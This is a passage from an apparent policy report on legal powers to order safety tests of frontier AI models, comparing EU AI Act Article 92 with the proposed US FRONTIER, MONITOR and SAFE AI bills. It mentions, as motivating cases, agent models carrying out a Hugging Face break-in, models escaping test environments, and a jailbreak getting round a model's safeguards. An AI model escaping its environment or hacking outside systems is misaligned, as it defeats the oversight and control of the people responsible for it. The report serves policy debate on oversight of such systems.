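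Developers can also capture the regulator without lobbying over the law. CAISI would need their help to design its tests, because they have much of the expertise, and whoever defines a benchmark for dangerous self-improvement decides what counts as dangerous. Khan considers this a more durable source of influence than the statute itself. Khan proposes published methods, independent validation and final authorship by the public agency. I don't think these would fully solve the problem, but they would make the influence easier to see.

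### Leaked secrets and political misuse

Every outside tester is one more person who could leak a trade secret or help someone steal a model's weights, so it matters where testing happens. METR's investigators worked in OpenAI's offices, and many useful tests don't require a copy of the weights to leave the company. The danger would be much greater if a government collected every developer's weights in one place, but it wouldn't have to do that to order tests when they are needed.

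Political misuse is harder to guard against. Cato worries that a government might "cry wolf" about safety to block companies it dislikes. Sexton asks whether the administration was already inclined to punish Anthropic after its relationship with the Department of War broke down, and whether a similar call about GPT-5.5 would have led to a similar order, though nobody has shown that it wouldn't have. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. That counts a little against the idea that the government was simply targeting Anthropic.

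The best safeguard is a law that makes officials state their reasons, apply published criteria and, if challenged, defend their decisions in court. Anthropic objected to the Fable order but said it would accept a power to block releases if the process was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Cato sees private verifiers as a further buffer between politicians and developers. Still, as-needed testing is more open to this abuse than an annual audit, because an official picks the target. A test order does far less damage than a ban, but repeated orders could tie up a company's best engineers and frighten its customers.

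### Disclosure, liability, insurance and a voluntary market

Some critics of mandatory testing prefer other remedies. Disclosure is the easiest to introduce, since companies already publish safety frameworks and several states require them. Cato values disclosure because, if something goes wrong, regulators can use the records to judge whether the company was negligent or unlucky. But Cato doesn't think disclosure should be used alone, and it welcomes the draft federal bill's use of licensed private verifiers to check the documents.

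Liability gives a developer a reason to prevent harm without telling it how. It can also cover dangers that no regulator thought to test for. Constantin notes that from December 9, 2026, the European Union will treat standalone software as a product under strict liability, so an injured person won't have to prove that the maker was careless. But the EU has this rule in addition to the AI Act, so its example doesn't support replacing oversight with liability. Khan mainly objects that damages paid after a catastrophe don't undo it. They may not even cover the losses, because a company can't pay more than it has. Liability works better for frequent, moderate harms, where courts can trace the cause and the defendant can still pay.

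Insurance could put some of that pressure on developers before an accident happens. An insurer that expected to pay for accidents would want to see test results before it sold a policy, and could charge careless developers more. But it would need a record of past losses to set the price, and none exists for the worst AI accidents. Insurers also cap what they pay, so victims or the state would still bear the largest losses. Developers that face little liability also have little reason to buy insurance.

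A voluntary assurance market would let developers pay for outside checks to win customers. Hadfield reports that some states are building these markets for everyday risks, such as unreliable business agents or chatbots that might steer a teenager toward self-harm, but considers catastrophic risks too serious for checks to be optional. Customers have much less reason to pay for proof that a product won't help someone attack a stranger than for proof that it works. Bullock adds that when developers choose and pay their auditors, the auditors compete to cause them the least trouble.

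None of these remedies can make a reluctant developer answer an urgent technical question, but they do reduce the number of such questions. Testing can also strengthen the remedies. Courts can use test reports as evidence, insurers can use them to set prices, and regulators can use them to check a company's published claims.

### Who wants which rules

The positions differ most over who should be able to stop a model.

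| Who | What they favor | Their interest |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei, Anthropic | Mandatory assessments and audits, with government power to block training or release | Sells frontier models, and lost one for over two weeks to an improvised order |
| OpenAI | Mandatory federal evaluation before release without power to block; annual audits | Sells frontier models, and wants one federal law to replace state rules on the same risks |
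| Coalition letter, ARI | Binding standards set by government, mandatory independent audits, and freedom for states to go further | Advocacy groups, some of which work mainly on AI safety |
| Sexton, Third Way | Mandatory vetting, with failed models kept off the market | A think tank that wants more government oversight here |
| Cato | Disclosure checked by private verifiers, without prescriptive vetting before release | A think tank committed to limited government |
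| Sacks | Product liability and market pressure | A presidential adviser and technology investor |

Sacks has extensive investments in AI, according to the Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), a hostile profile by a campaign group. His interests don't refute his argument about fixed costs, and Anthropic's interests don't refute its argument about universal compliance.

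Anthropic and OpenAI both support regulation, but they disagree about who should have the final say over a release. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that, two days before the Fable order, Amodei called for mandatory tests covering cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. Anthropic's accompanying framework would have let the government block or reverse the release of a model that failed. OpenAI's blueprint leaves the final decision with the developer, who would have to publish the findings and explain its response. That may be enough for most risks, but it would not stop a developer from publishing a warning of catastrophe and releasing the model anyway.

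### When a test on demand is better

As-needed testing is not central to any of these proposals, but it avoids several of the objections to them. Suppose developers release 20 covered models a year and a test takes 30 days. Requiring approval before release would cause 600 days of delay in total. If warnings arise about three of the models, as-needed tests would take 90 days in total, and customers could keep using the models during the tests unless the regulator separately ordered a halt.

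Ordering a test also involves an easier question than approving a release, because the official can ask about one reported failure rather than judge whether the model is safe enough overall. Its advantage over an annual audit is timing. The order against Fable came three days after its release, and an audit from the previous January could not have covered Amazon's technique.

These savings are worthwhile only if dangerous models produce warnings before they cause serious harm. A model that could help a small group make a biological weapon might give no public sign of danger until someone had used the weapon. Approval before release is better for such a model, if the test can detect the ability. It is also better for a powerful model whose developer plans to publish the weights, because nobody can recall the copies afterward. Khan notes that the developer can't observe incidents once the weights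 are out, so the regulator would receive fewer warnings.

An annual audit works better when a warning is not known outside the company. The signers of the September letter complain that developers have not been fully open about loss-of-control incidents with unreleased models. An auditor reading the logs might find an unreported incident.

Lawmakers can reduce these weaknesses by letting the regulator act on signs of danger before any harm occurs, such as a sharp rise in a model's hacking scores during the developer's own tests. Developers would then have to report such results even when nothing has gone wrong. For the few abilities that could cause irreversible harm on first use, the law would still need to require a test before release, and the regulator could issue orders as needed for problems that the test misses.

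## Choosing the legal form

A lawmaker who wants to give a regulator this power can start from existing laws and bills. A European Union law already in force lets officials test a general-purpose model without its developer's agreement. The U.S. Congress has three serious bills on frontier AI but has passed none of them. The table shows the position in early December 2026.

| Text | Status | How an outside check comes about |
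|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 92 | In force, usable since August 2, 2026 | The AI Office decides to evaluate a model, on one of two grounds |
| FRONTIER Act, July version (H.R. 9925) | In House committee since July 23 | Licensed private verifiers report at least every six months, and the regulator can order more |
| FRONTIER Act, revised version | Put forward in November | Private verifiers, without binding federal safety standards |
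| MONITOR Act | Announced in the Senate on December 3 | A developer needs approval before it releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government evaluators inside the companies test models before use |
| White House auditor deadline | Falls on December 31 | Developers hire outside safety auditors |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 1, 2026 | The law requires none |

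### Article 92, step by step

The AI Act puts the AI Office, a part of the European Commission, in charge of general-purpose models. According to the Commission's guide to *Article 92*, the office may evaluate a model itself, or the Commission may appoint independent experts to do so. The developer, which the Act calls the provider, must give access but doesn't choose the tester or design the test.

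Suppose the office hears that a simple trick gets a chatbot on sale in Europe to write working attack code, although the developer describes its safeguards as sound in its own documents. The office would normally begin by requesting documents under Article 91, which lets the Commission demand the technical documentation that developers must keep under the Act and anything else it needs to check compliance. The office can also open a "structured dialogue", in which the developer explains its internal testing and safeguards. The dialogue is optional, but it could make a test unnecessary if the developer has already found the trick and blocked it.

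If the answers don't settle the matter, the office needs a legal ground for an evaluation. Article 92 offers two:

- **Compliance.** The office may check whether a developer is meeting its obligations, but only where the information it gathered under Article 91 is insufficient. This ground covers any general-purpose model.
- **Systemic risk.** The office may investigate systemic risks at the level of the whole Union. This ground covers only the most capable class, the general-purpose models with systemic risk.

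The office has to request information first only on the compliance ground. On the risk ground it could skip that step, which would matter after an accident. The Act defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to the abilities of the most capable models, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale through the products built on them. The office doesn't have to suspect a breach of the law, so a developer could meet every obligation and still have to open its model to testers. That seems right, since a model can be dangerous in a way that no rule anticipated. The office would probably want the documents anyway, because testers who don't know what the developer has already tried will spend days repeating it.

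The Act also gives outside scientists a formal way to prompt an evaluation. A scientific panel of independent experts can send the office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at Union level. The alert must describe the facts and give the panel's reasons. Article 92 mentions such an alert as a typical occasion for using the risk ground ("in particular following"), so the office can act without one. It can also decline to act on an alert, because the article uses "may" throughout. Part of an alert's value is political, because an official whom a company accuses of bias can point to a reasoned request from people outside the Commission.

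Before evaluating a model on either ground, the office must consult the European Artificial Intelligence Board, where each member state has a representative, but it doesn't need the Board's agreement. Article 92 sets no time limit for the consultation, so its length depends on how quickly 27 governments can look at the case.

The next step is the decision ordering access. Article 92 requires the request to state its legal basis, purpose and reasons, the deadline, and the fines for refusing. In July, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) added that the decision must also specify the technical means, tools, components and conditions of access. The decision may also set minimum requirements for how fast the developer's system responds and how many queries it can handle.

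That last item addresses evaluators' complaints about low usage limits in voluntary testing. Under the implementing regulation, developers must make sure that no technical or other constraint materially impedes an appropriate evaluation. Access must suit the evaluation's purpose and can extend to the model's weights. If the Commission appoints experts, the developer may submit reasoned objections to their independence or competence but can't veto their appointment. A developer can also challenge a Commission decision in the EU's courts, though filing a case doesn't by itself suspend the decision.

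The power is only four months old, so we have to judge its strength mostly from its text. On paper it is stronger than anything METR had at OpenAI, because a company can't narrow the inquiry by contract. But the Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. The model behind most of the Hugging Face break-in was an internal research model, so OpenAI's lawyers could have argued that Article 92 didn't cover it, and they might have won.

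### National authorities and high-risk systems

Article 92 doesn't cover the hiring programs and medical devices that the AI Act calls high-risk. National market surveillance authorities, which also check whether other products meet EU safety law, are mainly responsible for those. When such an authority has sufficient reason to think that an AI system presents a risk, it must evaluate whether the system complies with the Act, while the AI Office's evaluations under Article 92 are optional.

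The Act also provides a second route for bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as an equality agency. If rejected applicants complain about a hiring program and the documentation doesn't show whether the program discriminates, the agency can make a reasoned request for a technical test, which the market surveillance authority must then organize. This is a clear example of as-needed testing, because the agency must have a specific doubt and try to resolve it from the documentation before requesting a test.

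The authorities cannot fully use these powers yet, because the EU has postponed the requirements they would check. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments adopted in 2026, moved the main duties for systems on the Act's list of sensitive uses from August 2026 to December 2, 2027. For AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, the duties now apply from August 2, 2028.

### The FRONTIER Act's two kinds of outside check

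Under the main American bill, by contrast, the regulator would license private organizations to examine developers, and it could order those organizations to examine a developer again. It wouldn't usually run tests itself.

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives in July. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party. The bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would write the rules and grant the licenses.

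Large developers would have to publish a safety framework and hire a third party every year to audit whether they follow it. The very largest would also have to retain an independent verification organization, a private body with a federal license, to judge whether the framework and the company's practices are good enough. For example, if a framework promised to spend one afternoon testing whether each new model can help with biological weapons, the auditor would check that the company did the testing, and the verification organization would judge whether one afternoon is enough.

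Under the bill's unusual standard, a developer's risk mitigation is acceptable if it ensures that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. If a verifier simply compared expected values, a model with expected benefits of $10 billion and a 5% chance of causing a $100 billion disaster would pass, because the expected loss is $5 billion. Few people would accept that risk at a nuclear plant. The regulator could set stricter minimum requirements for assessments, but the definition itself favors profitable models. It also requires a verifier to forecast a product's benefits, which is a different skill from testing for biological weapons risks.

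The verifier would decide how often to report, but at least every six months, and its reports would go to the regulator and the developer at the same time. OpenAI, by contrast, could ask for redactions before METR published anything. Under the bill, the verifier must also send a supplemental report within seven days, without waiting for the regulator to act, if new information or a new ability in a model convinces it that an earlier favorable finding no longer holds. This helps with warnings that never leave the company, because the verifier would already have a right of access to the company's records, staff and systems.

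### Section 5(h) and its three grounds

Section 5(h) of the FRONTIER Act contains the as-needed power. "At any time", the Under Secretary may require one of the very largest developers to obtain an ad hoc assessment, or require a licensed verifier to prepare a report. The Under Secretary must determine that this is necessary for one of three purposes:

1. to reproduce or validate the findings of an earlier assessment;
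2. to evaluate whether the developer has carried out the corrective actions that a verifier recommended;
3. to monitor significant changes in risk, including after a critical safety incident or a substantial modification to a model, system or operation.

Amazon's report about Fable would easily have given the regulator grounds to order an assessment. If a verifier had earlier found Fable's safeguards adequate, the regulator could have ordered a check of that finding. A newly discovered way around the safeguards is also arguably a significant change in risk. If a verifier had recommended the fix, the regulator could have ordered another assessment after Anthropic trained its new filter, to see whether the filter worked.

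The Hugging Face break-in would probably have qualified too. The bill counts "loss of control" of a frontier model as a critical safety incident, whether or not anyone gets hurt. This idea comes from the bill's discussion draft, the Great American AI Act. The Future of Privacy Forum noted in *Frontier AI Goes Federal* that the draft, unlike the state laws, didn't require actual harm before an event counted as a critical safety incident. The only behavior during evaluations that the July bill excludes is a model deceiving its developers in a test designed to provoke deception. The bill doesn't define loss of control, so the term's meaning could be disputed. That might not matter much, because the word "including" in the third ground means that the regulator can act on a change in risk without proving that an incident occurred. The verifier's work would also cover models that a company uses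 only internally.

So the grounds are broad. The weaker points are in what the regulator would get and when.

The bill defines an "assessment" as a review of whether a developer's framework, governance, risk monitoring and mitigation are adequate, which need not include testing a model. To get a license, a verifier would have to submit a plan listing its benchmarks and methods, so most assessments would presumably include some testing. But section 5(h) doesn't expressly let the regulator order a specific test, such as running a particular prompt on a particular model and reporting the result. The regulator might ask a narrow question and receive a general review. A sentence in the bill or later regulations could fix this.

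It would also take time before the power could be used, because only a licensed verifier can carry out an assessment. If the bill became law on January 1, 2027, the licensing rules would be due by June 30. Verifiers would then have to apply, and the largest developers would have up to a year after the first suitable license was issued to hire a verifier. Regular assessments might not begin until the second half of 2028. An ad hoc order could come sooner, but only once a verifier held a license.

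Section 5(h) sets no deadline for the assessment and doesn't require the regulator to give written reasons, hear the company or consult anyone. A developer could still sue under general administrative law. The bill's safeguards are much stronger for emergency orders, which need a written finding and come with a hearing. The difference may reflect a belief that an assessment alone does little harm. That is mostly true of a single order, but less true of a series aimed at a company that has annoyed the White House.

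Another clause, which would have helped Anthropic in June, makes the bill's emergency orders the only way any federal official, including the president, can restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. An administration could still try to restrict a model on other grounds.

### Tips, lawsuits and the verifiers' license

Employees are a good source of the warnings that can trigger a test. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Americans for Responsible Innovation criticized the July bill for giving whistleblowers no way to report violations. The bill tells the regulator to set up a confidential channel through which any member of the public can report a critical safety incident, and an employee could presumably use it. But the regulator is required to review only the reports that developers send in and may ignore the rest. The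 channel also covers only critical safety incidents, so an engineer who saw the company cutting its tests short would have nothing to report through it until something went wrong.

Supporters of the bill are counting on competition among verifiers. In a comment carried by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman, co-founder of Fathom, a group that promotes this model, called for a market of verifiers "who are accountable for real-world outcomes". The bill holds verifiers accountable almost entirely through their licenses. The regulator must revoke a verifier's license if models the verifier approved turn out not to meet the standard, unless the verifier had spotted the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. Victims of catastrophic harm could rarely sue a licensed verifier, because the bill grants immunity from such claims except over deaths and serious injuries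 caused by the verifier's willful misconduct.

The case for this immunity is that a small firm that could owe billions after one wrong judgment would refuse the work or find no insurer. But losing a license after a catastrophe is a weak penalty compared with the damage, and it works only if the regulator is willing to shut down one of its few verifiers.

### The revised FRONTIER Act, MONITOR and SAFE AI

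Trahan released a summary of an updated bill on November 19, Targeted News Service reported. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the bill with two newer proposals. All three would put a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations, and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

The last point is a big change from July. The July bill would have barred states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers for risk disclosure, incident reporting, or outside audits and verification. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that favors the bill, expected it to override new state laws in those areas but mostly leave states in charge of how people use AI. The ban would have covered a state law requiring developers to give evaluators access to a model, so no state could have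 created its own power to order tests. States could still have set rules for the AI their own agencies buy, such as refusing to buy unaudited models.

Trahan's revised bill has lost its Republican partner for now. Obernolte is not formally on it, but Hashim and colleagues report that Trahan is still talking to him. Verifiers would still report on developers under the bill, but Hashim and colleagues call it the least prescriptive of the three because it has no binding federal safety standards.

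Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, announced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. It is a licensing law that would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalize the Trump administration's current approach. Private verification organizations would conduct the examinations, as in the FRONTIER Act.

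Under a licensing law, the regulator would hardly need a power to order tests before a model's release, because it could withhold approval until it had an answer. It would need that power after release, when new questions can still arise. Amazon's report, for instance, came when Fable was already on sale. Without a power to order later tests, the regulator could only leave the model alone or take it off the market, the same choice it had in June.

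The SAFE AI Act comes from Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican. They published an outline on November 19 and a discussion draft soon afterward. Hashim and colleagues judge it the strongest of the three. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before internal use or release. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release. CAISI could also require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow.

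In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, Jacobs calls the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states. Maloy emphasizes having outsiders check the companies' work. This is a modest way to describe putting federal staff in the companies' offices, and it may show how a Republican can win support for such a plan.

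Evaluators already working inside a company don't need a special order to look into a warning. At OpenAI, they could have started asking about the agents' message boards in May. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), Schiff called "truly independent monitors" inside the companies one of the most promising suggestions and wanted a law to require them everywhere.

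The main problem with SAFE AI is that most of its measures would not take effect until 18 months after the bill passed, although the Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers almost at once. Developers could release several generations of models before federal evaluators started work. Any of these bills would need a transition period, though, and the July FRONTIER Act would have been at least as slow to start regular assessments.

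### The White House's December 31 deadline

The White House has moved faster than Congress. Its SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors, Hashim and colleagues reported on December 4.

A deadline for hiring an auditor is easier to meet than one for receiving the auditor's findings. A developer could sign a contract just before the deadline and not see any findings for months. The value of those findings would then depend on the contract, as it does in voluntary testing.

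The deadline's legal force looks uncertain. The June executive order set up only a voluntary framework, and Ball and Frazier found no older statute that clearly lets a president compel tests. If the deadline rests on the developers' voluntary accord of September, a company that ignored it would break a promise but probably not the law. The administration could still make the company regret it, as the Fable order showed. Most developers will probably comply, both because of this pressure and because hiring an auditor costs them little. But the pressure works only while the White House cares about the subject, and it gives auditors no right to see what a developer prefers to withhold.

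### What the states require

California's SB 53 is mostly a disclosure law. Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework, report incidents, and release a report with each new model. The framework must describe how the developer uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and the model report must state how far outside evaluators were involved. A developer can apparently comply by writing that none were involved. SB 53 doesn't require an outside audit or let any state official order a test. An earlier version would have required annual audits from 2030, but legislators dropped that requirement before passing the bill.

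California's attorney general can sue a developer that breaks its own published framework. To win, the state has to find out what happened inside the company, but the law gives it no inspector or evaluator to do so. Much depends on how officials use the powers they have. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, argues that California's choices in implementing the law will affect AI governance well beyond the state. A separate California proposal would place auditors inside companies.

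Illinois's SB 315 requires an annual audit, which California left out. Massachusetts has a pending provision, Section 164, that has split the AI companies. An annual audit is practical for a state because officials don't need to know which model is dangerous or employ anyone who could test it. They only need to read the report and check that a competent auditor did the work. Using a power to order tests when something goes wrong is much harder for a state agency, because someone there has to understand the warning and decide what to ask.

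### What each form makes easy and hard

Legal forms differ in who suffers from delay. Under Article 92, a developer can keep selling its model while the AI Office evaluates it, so a company with something to hide gains by answering slowly. The European Commission has to counter this with deadlines and the threat of fines. Under a licensing law such as MONITOR, the developer can't sell until the regulator is satisfied, so it has a strong reason to answer quickly. But the regulator has less reason to hurry, and if it is short of staff, the applicant has to wait. OpenAI's blueprint avoids this by excusing developers from its requirement when the agency is late, but Khan points out that the requirement then binds only to the extent that the agency has the capacity to keep up.

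Licensing also focuses on release, so it does little about a model that escapes from a training run. The same is true of any power that applies only to products on the market. SAFE AI's tests before internal use and the FRONTIER Act's coverage of internal risks are better designed for the Hugging Face case.

Urgent questions are easier to answer with private verifiers who already work with the developer. They know its systems and have access to them, so an order under section 5(h) could produce work the next morning, whereas testers whom the AI Office sends in under Article 92 may need weeks to set up. But the regulator would learn about the company largely through the verifiers, and would have to wait for a market to develop that hardly exists now. Khan notes that with roughly five frontier labs, government testing could be both faster and more independent than building a private industry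 from scratch. That argument seems strong while the number stays near five, but it would weaken if cheaper training brought dozens of developers under the law.

For as-needed testing, section 5(h) is the most useful American text to copy, because its grounds are wide enough to cover a jailbreak, a failed fix or an escape. Article 92 is the better guide to how an official should use such a power. A lawmaker could combine them by keeping section 5(h)'s three grounds, stating expressly that an order may require a specific test of a specific model, and making the regulator write down the question, the reason for asking it and the deadline for an answer. An official could write this in an afternoon. Testers would then know what to look for, and a judge could review the regulator's reasons if the company claimed that the order was a punishment.

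## Deciding which models are covered and when a test is ordered

An order under section 5(h) can go only to a developer that the FRONTIER Act classes as "very large". Lawmakers who copy the section's grounds for an order also have to decide whether to copy the thresholds for that class, which are weaker than the grounds. Wide grounds don't help if the dangerous model belongs to a company the law doesn't cover, or if nobody tells the regulator that something has gone wrong.

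### Computation, money, capability and use

Laws can pick out models or their developers by five main measures.

| Measure | Ease of checking | What it covers needlessly | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training computation | Fairly easy, from the developer's records | Old or inefficient models | Efficiently trained models |
| Revenue | Easy, from the accounts | Big companies with weak models | Rich labs that sell nothing yet |
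| Spending on AI | Fairly easy, though firms must divide shared costs | Lavish spenders with poor results | Cheap imitators of the best models |
| Capability | Hard, because somebody has to test the model | Strong models with few dangerous abilities | Abilities that nobody measured |
| Use | Fairly easy, from contracts and marketing | Simple programs in sensitive jobs | General models without a listed use |

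Training computation, counted in arithmetic operations, became the usual measure because a developer can estimate it before training begins and a regulator can check it against records of chips and running time. California and New York set the threshold at 10^26 operations. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations belongs to the most capable class. The European Commission can also add a model below that threshold because of its abilities or reach.

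Revenue and spending thresholds spare small firms, which partly addresses David Sacks's complaint about fixed costs. But a company's finances are only loosely related to how dangerous its models are.

Capability is the criterion closest to what a regulator cares about. But somebody has to test a model to find out whether the law allows a test, so in practice the developer's own scores would often decide the matter, and a developer could be tempted to report low ones. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of a post by Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, reports his argument that a developer can hardly make a model look generally weak without either selling a worse product or lying, and that an auditor has a fair chance of catching the lie. This seems right for broad ability, but it is less reassuring for a narrow one, such as skill with pathogens, because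 most customers would never miss it.

### The FRONTIER Act's three classes

The July bill defines a frontier model as one that took more than 10^26 operations to train. (The printed text has "10✖26", which is 260, but clearly means 10^26.) It then sorts the developers of these models by their revenue and AI spending over the previous 36 months.

| Class | Revenue | AI development spending | Main duties |
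|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Any | Report on each new model, and report critical incidents |
| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Safety framework and yearly compliance audit |
| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Licensed verifier, and as-needed assessments |

Today's leading companies should meet the spending test easily. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You). Some of that pays for answering customers' queries, which the bill doesn't appear to count as development. But even if only a third counted, four such quarters would meet the test.

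Requiring a developer to meet both criteria to enter a class leaves a gap. Suppose a new lab raises $20 billion, spends $12 billion of it on training, and sells nothing because it uses its best model for its own research. With no revenue, it would count as neither large nor very large. It would have to report incidents to the government, but no auditor or verifier would examine it, and the regulator couldn't order an assessment.

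The bill's emergency orders, by contrast, apply to frontier developers of any size. The government could therefore suspend the new lab's model but would have no express power to order a test first, much as with Fable in June. Dropping the revenue requirement would fix this at little cost to small firms, since a company that has spent $10 billion on AI can afford a verifier.

The 36-month window also delays coverage of a fast-growing company. A company that starts spending $1.5 billion a quarter takes seven quarters to reach $10 billion, and then has 90 days to hire a verifier.

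### Most Claude models fall below the line

On December 4, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that set new performance records, took fewer than 10^26 operations, which casts doubt on that figure. The disclosure appeared in Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), and Radar Digital covered it in *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, added that many of the models had used far fewer operations.

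This matters for the bill only if Anthropic's figure covers the same training as the bill's total, which includes the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other substantial modification. Training has two main stages: pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, and later work such as reinforcement learning, in which it practices tasks and gets rewards. A figure for pretraining alone would be a poor guide to the bill's total. But *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that McCandlish clarified that Anthropic's figure includes the later stages, so it matches the bill's total on the biggest point.

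They could still differ on a model built from an earlier one, because the bill would add the earlier model's computation and it's less clear whether Anthropic does. Neither count clearly includes failed experiments or the computation used to make artificial training data.

"Most" also allows for exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, guesses that Mythos and Fable used more than 10^26 operations, and that Opus 5.5 probably did too. If so, Anthropic would still be a frontier developer, and the regulator could have ordered an assessment of Fable after Amazon's report. But this is one person's estimate, and a regulator shouldn't have to settle how many operations a model used before it can investigate a jailbreak.

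The regulator would have a weak case for ordering a test of Claude models below the frontier threshold, because the bill requires a safety framework to cover each frontier model and defines adequate protection in terms of the risks from frontier models. The third ground in section 5(h) mentions a modification to a developer's "model", without the word "frontier", so the regulator could argue that this ground covers the other models too, though Anthropic's lawyers would have a decent reply.

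Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 operations in a single training run, 机器之心 reports. A newcomer that never exceeded that amount would not count as a frontier developer under the bill, however capable its models were.

The regulator couldn't correct this, because the bill only lets it raise the thresholds. Yet the bill also requires the regulator to take account of advances in algorithmic efficiency, which are a reason to lower them. If efficiency tripled every year, a model that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 10^25 in two years, around when the regulator's first compulsory review of the thresholds would be due.

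California has a better procedure. Under the state's SB 53, a department recommends updates to the definitions so that they keep applying to developers at the frontier, as the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* explains. The department cannot make those changes itself. In a finding in *California SB 53* (2025), the California Legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may come to pose significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation.

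Since June, Anthropic has proposed lowering the computation threshold to 10^25 operations. That would help for a year or two, but it would also cover a growing number of mediocre models. A more durable rule would use computation or spending to identify developers, then cover all their general-purpose models above a set level of capability. The regulator could add other models by a written decision with reasons, as the European Commission can.

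The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) goes much further, recommending state baseline standards for all AI companies and independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. That would close the gap in the law, but it would leave the regulator with far more companies than it could test, so the choice of what triggers a test would matter even more.

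### Internal, modified and open-weight models

A power to order tests only on released models could miss a developer's most capable model, which may be unreleased. On Anthropic's internal capability index, an unreleased model from November scores 186.3, compared with 179.4 for Fable 5.2, the company's best released model.

Under the FRONTIER Act, large developers would normally have to send the regulator a summary of the catastrophic risks from internal use every three months. California's SB 53 created a similar duty. At the current pace, a developer could go through two generations of models between summaries. Anthropic's internal models from August and September, for example, are six points apart on its index. The regulator could ask for an extra notice whenever a developer starts using a clearly stronger model internally.

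When one company modifies another's model, it can be unclear who is responsible. Suppose one company publishes the weights of a model that took 3 × 10^26 operations to train, and another uses 10^24 more to make it better at hacking. The result is arguably a frontier model, but the second company did less than 1% of the training, so it probably isn't a frontier developer. An emergency order against the original model would normally apply to the modified version too, but there is no such rule for as-needed assessments. A law could let the regulator order a test from whoever controls the version that caused concern, provided the order is limited to that version. This would depart from current practice. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that California and New York put duties only on developers. California's failed SB 1047 would also have put duties on computing providers and auditors.

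The bill treats publishing a model's weights as a "substantial modification", which is one of the grounds for an assessment. But once the weights are published, it's too late to recall the copies. The decision to publish should trigger the assessment instead, with enough notice for a test before release.

### Six possible triggers

A trigger can either require the regulator to order a test or allow it to. Few events are serious and clear enough to justify requiring a test. For most events, the regulator would do better to start by asking the developer a quick question and order a test only if the answer leaves real doubt.

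**An incident** is the most natural trigger, because there is already evidence of harm or a near miss. But not every incident calls for a test of the model. The FRONTIER Act counts stolen weights as a critical safety incident, and testing the model would not show how the thief got in. A more worrying problem is that an incident trigger can miss cases. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California officials decided the Hugging Face break-in did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. A wider definition only helps if the company notices the incident. The FRONTIER Act gives a developer 72 hours to report after it has good reason to believe that an incident has occurred, but OpenAI took at least a week to realize that its own models were responsible for the break-in.

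Wider reporting would also bring in more reports than anyone could follow up with tests. The California governor's office counts dozens of recent cases in which models escaped test environments and exploited outside systems. Ziosi and colleagues expect early design choices, including how to sort such reports, to shape California's system for years.

**A large jump in capability** can give warning before anyone gets hurt, if people can agree on what counts as large. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no scale for AI ability has equal steps, as a thermometer does. Five points at the top of an index may represent a much larger or smaller gain in ability than five points lower down. Measurement error can also cause false alarms. In Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the model Gemini 3 Pro scores 154 on a public capability index, with a margin of error from about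 151.5 to 158.4, so a rise of two or three points could be noise.

Different measures can also give different results. METR estimates that OpenAI's pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text, has fallen four to ten times faster since early 2026 than in the years before. Capability scores haven't sped up to match, so a trigger based on loss would have gone off, while one based on the scores might not have. Loss also doesn't capture what reinforcement learning adds. Three successive Claude Sonnet models had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index.

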